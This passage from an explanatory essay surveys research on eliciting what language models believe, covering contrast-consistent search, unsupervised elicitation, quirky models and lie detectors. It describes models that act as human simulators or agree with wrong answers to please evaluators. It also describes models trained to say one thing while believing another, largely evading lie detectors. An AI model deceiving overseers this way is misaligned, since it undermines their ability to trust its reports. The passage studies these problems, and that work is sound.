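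Lang and Forré describe each thing an AI does by two lists of numbers, with one number in each list for every feature the human cares about. One list gives the features that are actually present, and the other gives those the human believes are present. Her score is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much she values it. They aim to work out her values from her scores.

In one of their examples, the features of a program are a security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees a valid program with a vulnerability, (1, 0, 0, 1), but misses the vulnerability and takes the program to be (0, 0, 0, 1). If she notices no vulnerability in any other program either, we can't tell from her scores whether she hates vulnerabilities or loves them. But if she also scores a second (1, 0, 0, 1) program and sees it correctly, we can work out her values.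 If she gives the first program 4 points and the second −6, she must value validity at 4 and a vulnerability at −10. The calculation works even though she is wrong about the first program, because the developers have recorded what she believed about it.

In effect, Lang and Forré keep the answers of Christiano's two reporters in separate lists. A well-informed direct translator would provide the list of real features, and a human simulator would provide the list of believed features. An interpreter who maximizes agreement loses the distinction between real and believed features.

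Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré ask when developers could use a substitute. They prove that a substitute is good enough if a single matrix turns its features into the human's and also turns its account of the human's beliefs into her actual beliefs. They call such a matrix a belief-compatible linear ontology translation. The substitute can then represent everything the human's list could, and if the scores leave no ambiguity, it leads to the right values.

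A linear translation multiplies features by fixed weights and adds the results. If the predictor records how much diamond there is at each point in space, a linear translation can compute the amount in the vault by giving points inside a weight of 1 and points outside a weight of 0. But Christiano and colleagues also imagine a translator that detects the diamond by checking whether two of the predictor's variables are equal, and no weighted sum can do that in general.

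Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, but they report no experiment. Their theorem specifies what a good substitute would have to do, but it gives developers no way to check the list of real features where people can't see what is real, which is the difficulty in the vault.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the model could learn how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging. After training, they gave the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data. To elicit latent knowledge, developers would describe an evaluator who can't be fooled.

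Harris and colleagues trained a small language model to check one-digit sums that a user claimed to have solved. Each training prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, from 33% to 100%, and more suggestible evaluators gave larger rewards for agreeing with a wrong sum. When tested with a stated suggestibility of 0%, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the suggestibility descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine training runs, and in three of those runs the model still agreed with wrong answers.

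The reward rule made this easier than it sounds. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on suggestibility. Rejecting it therefore earned more whenever the stated suggestibility was below about 67%. The model had to reject wrong sums at 0% as well, after earning points for doing so between 33% and 67%.

The other experiment was a harder test, because none of the training examples showed the desired behaviour. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political writing with four different slants, each labelled, and then asked it for writing that would suit an unbiased evaluator. Another AI model judged 64.8% of its paired responses to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The model had scored 82.0% before training on the slanted writing, so the labels prevented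 slightly less than half of the drop.

Both experiments involved only things that people know. A model that can add one-digit numbers needs only a reason to say what it can already work out, and the experimenters could check every answer. In the vault case, they would describe an evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows, but they couldn't supply any answer that only such an evaluator could give.

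Harris and colleagues mention the objection that a model may treat the description of its evaluator as a clue to who will really judge its answers. Told that the judge is "an evaluator who can't be fooled", it might simulate the best human experts and repeat their mistakes. They expect a model to take the description at face value to some extent, but say they are uncertain. If every evaluator in training was as good as its description, a model that takes descriptions literally would perform the same in training as one that tries to infer who the real evaluators are. The developers would then have to find out how the model interprets the description, which they couldn't learn from their own answers.

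## Can a model's beliefs be identified without human opinion as the answer key?

An interpreter who applies charity presumes that a speaker's beliefs are coherent and mostly true. She needs her own opinion of the facts to presume truth, but to presume coherence she only needs to know which sentences contradict each other. Some AI researchers have therefore dropped the presumption of truth and searched language models for internal states that are coherent in the way beliefs ought to be. If this worked, nobody would have to supply the answers that can turn a reporter into a human simulator, and a mistaken rule about white gills could do no damage.

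### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs yes/no questions but not their correct answers. For each question, the researchers write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run a language model on both and record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. They then subtract the average activations for all texts with the same ending from each text's activations. Otherwise the most obvious difference within every pair would be the last word.

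They then train a probe, a small separate calculation that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into that range. The researchers hope that the number will be the probability that the text is true. If *p*₁ is the number for the "Yes" text and *p*₂ the number for the "No" text, training looks for weights that minimize the average, over all questions, of the loss

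[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + [min(*p*₁, *p*₂)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

| *p*₁ ("Yes" is true) | *p*₂ ("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
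| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows both score zero, although they give opposite answers on whether cats are mammals. A probe that reverses every answer is as coherent as one that gets everything right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers, though in practice a few easy questions would be enough. They also suggest that one could avoid even this by joining statements with "and". Two statements are both true less often than either one is, so if joining them makes one of the probe's two answers rarer, that answer should mean "true".

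The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions, and left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of those sets. Probes trained without the correct answers were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. In another test, the researchers started the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall, so the model seems to have still represented answers that it no longer gave.

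### Banana, Shed and Alice

Coherence is easy to achieve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. The loss is zero because each pair adds up to 1 and every value is either 0 or 1. With a hundred questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such ways to answer, all with zero loss.

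A real probe can express only some of these patterns, and which one it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with probes meant to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probes' accuracy at this task fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many had instead learned to detect the added word, with 100% accuracy.

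They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and stated what she thought of each one, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in the film experiment the probes may just have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That explanation doesn't fit the company experiment, where the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the final question.

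The Alice experiment matters more than the banana one, because representing what people believe helps a model predict human writing. A model will predict an astrology column better if it tracks what astrologers think, and astrologers don't usually assert both a claim and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods that add further consistency tests to have the same problem.

The mushroom interpreter and the system, for example, disagree about ten kinds, but each gives one verdict on every kind, so both views have a loss of zero. A stricter test of coherence would catch some human mistakes. If it covered all the relevant sentences, it would find the conflict when someone puts the chance of disease at 0.95 while accepting figures that imply 0.02. But a belief that white-gilled mushrooms are safe need not conflict with anything else the interpreter thinks, so a coherence test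 cannot eliminate a false view that people have worked out carefully.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for more than consistency. Their algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels that a language model finds mutually predictable, which means that the model can guess each label well after seeing the rest. The score for a set of labels is

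α × (sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions),

where the model assigns each probability after seeing all the other labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.4. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5 for each, the sum is about −2.8. The count of contradictions stops the algorithm from giving every example the same label, which would be very easy to predict. The algorithm begins with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score improves.

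Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. On a test of common misconceptions, their accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct answers and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On a test of helpfulness, it was 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from human annotators. But the researchers had defined the right answers to the helpfulness test by a majority vote of four people, so the algorithm had beaten individual annotators at predicting what most annotators would choose.

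Only one of the paper's tasks was chosen because models do much better at it than people. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The algorithm reached about 80%, and so did training on the correct answers, which came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender. So the accuracy of human annotators did not limit the accuracy of the method.

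The method really did succeed, but this was an easy test of whether it can avoid human opinion. The annotators were close to guessing, since they were right only 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training. Unlike the physicians' belief in bloodletting, guesses don't form a theory that could compete with the truth. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also found less hidden knowledge to bring out. In their tests, the model was already right about 75% of the time when simply asked, about ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported. They had trouble reproducing the algorithm's results, and came close to them on several tasks with simpler methods, such as showing a model its own earlier answers as examples.

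The test of misconceptions would be more relevant, since it sets the truth against things that many people believe, but some of the correct answers may have leaked into the algorithm. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the consistency check required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever the answer key gave them the same label. Suppose that someone asks for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and every proposed answer is wrong. The check then allows only that all the answers are true or that all are false, so a model that recognises one as wrong can label the rest correctly without judging them separately.

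Human opinion also enters through the model itself. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes coherence as how likely a set of answers is according to a pretrained model, and concludes that the whole procedure is only semi-supervised. The model learned from human text which answers go together and what people mean by "true", so the algorithm doesn't have to choose between two opposite directions. Wen and colleagues designed a test that the algorithm should fail, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. The algorithm did no better than chance, because the model hadn't learned to associate good poems with the sun.

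### When truth isn't the most prominent feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for conditions in which these methods fail. It altered a set of mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, so that a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two. A character's opinion is evidently more salient to models than punctuation is.

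They also used statements by politicians and other public figures, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. In a third test they mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed answer, and the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. That confidence is hardly surprising for contrast-consistent search, since half of its loss penalises uncertainty.

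An earlier fix, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorted activations into clusters and adjusted each cluster separately to remove whatever distinguished them. Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this, and it didn't change their conclusions. Combining many probes helped with some distractions, but no method was reliable. The models were fairly small by current standards and answered without writing out their reasoning, so stronger models may do better. But people want these methods for questions that nobody can answer, where a probe's output wouldn't reveal that it had learned political leaning by mistake.

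### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can also limit their use of human answers to questions where people are almost certainly right. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 17 + 21 = 48. They made 96 such models, covering twelve subjects.

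They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one; guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions reached 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the difference between those two scores. Even when a model gave Bob's wrong answers, its activations contained most of the information needed to give the right ones.

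Contrast-consistent search is attractive mainly because researchers can run it on hard questions for which they have no answers. It recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions, but just 15% when Mallen and colleagues ran it on all the questions, including Bob's.

The experiment is encouraging about models that say things they don't represent as true, but less informative about human simulators. Bob's mistakes were added late to models that had already learned the subjects, whereas a model learns what people believe throughout its training. Canavan and colleagues included a probe trained on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, and a distracting opinion in the prompt hurt that probe too. The same kind of probe did well at picking out malicious computer commands with a larger model, scoring 0.87 on the same scale, but it scored only 0.67 with a smaller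 one.

In June 2026, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) put the same hope to a harder test. Cooney trained 13 models to say one thing while believing another, and confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. According to a post about the paper, most earlier test models didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. When Cooney merely told models to lie, all four lie detectors in the study worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when lies and honest answers were weighted equally. That figure overstates how well the judge would do in general, because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident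 claims about what a model believes.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Probes can also find information that a model never uses. Someone could work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph, but the photograph has no beliefs about the time. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that contrast-consistent search and another probing method failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail even if language models have beliefs.

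*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects some critics' argument that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. The paper replies that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and in the process they came to track the truth about some things.

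Herrmann and Levinstein explain why researchers have to look inside a language model to identify its beliefs. Offering a person bets can reveal what they think is likely, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and change its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a state is like a belief. The state should be accurate, be coherent, and work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

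The test of accuracy again depends on human opinion, because researchers have to compare the state with answers they trust, which they have only for questions that people can settle. They can hope that a state which is accurate about cities, arithmetic and food will also be accurate about unfamiliar poisons, since it works the same way everywhere. Mallen and colleagues relied on the same hope when they trained probes on easy questions. But a state that represents human opinion would also pass the test, just as a human simulator does well in training on easy cases.

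### What internal evidence adds

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this research with radical interpretation. Davidson started from behaviour and Lewis from the physical facts, but researchers can start from the computational facts about a network. Chalmers notes that most theories of mental content rely on what normally causes a state and what the state goes on to do.

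A probe gives evidence only about what a state correlates with. Researchers have to change the state to find out what it does. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square held a black or a white piece. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe read white instead of black on one square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which shows that it was using that state as its record of the board.

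Such experiments need careful interpretation. In another case, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when asked what tower Rome has, the model didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed some of what the model said about the tower, but hardly gave it a new belief.

Chalmers proposes the larger goal of thought logging, in which one system keeps a running list of another's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log has to distinguish between kinds of attitude, because expecting a war is very different from wanting one. Since a system may have infinitely many beliefs, Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes.

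Nobody has a broad and reliable way to identify a model's beliefs without using human opinion as the answer key, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Most probes test for one sentence at a time, which someone has to choose in advance, and training them usually requires knowing when the sentence is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions newer tools that train a second model to describe activations in words. These tools can cover more than a fixed list of sentences, but the second model has to learn from examples of correct descriptions, so there is still the problem of who supplies the answers.

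### Two labels in one system

Suppose the mushroom system has a second internal label, H, which it applies to the thirty kinds the interpreter thinks are poisonous. It uses H to predict which mushrooms she will pick. T expresses the system's own view, while H expresses its model of the interpreter's view. Both labels are coherent, and if she judges their accuracy by her own opinion, H scores higher, as the human simulator did.

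An experimenter can tell the labels apart by how the system uses them. They could switch T off for one white-gilled kind and see whether the system now lets it into food. They could then restore T, switch H on, and see whether the system stops expecting the interpreter to pick that kind but still refuses to cook it. Neither test requires knowing whether the mushroom is poisonous. Internal evidence can therefore identify a system's own view even when the system also has an excellent model of the human one, but coherence contributes very little to this.

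The interpreter still has to rely on her own opinions here. She has to recognise what counts as keeping a mushroom out of food and assume that the system wants to protect the guests, just as the weak chess player had to assume that the program wanted to win. Both are easier for her to judge than the chemistry of white-gilled mushrooms.

The test is harder to apply to a language model. If training has mainly rewarded a model for writing what people would write or approve of, it may rely on its representation of human opinion for nearly everything it says. Altering that representation would change most of its answers, so a researcher who judged only by what the model uses might mistake it for the model's own view. Researchers would need a task where the model succeeds even though following human opinion leads to failure, such as predicting experimental results that experts get wrong. They could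 then look for the internal state that produced the correct predictions and test whether the model also relies on it when nobody can check the answer.
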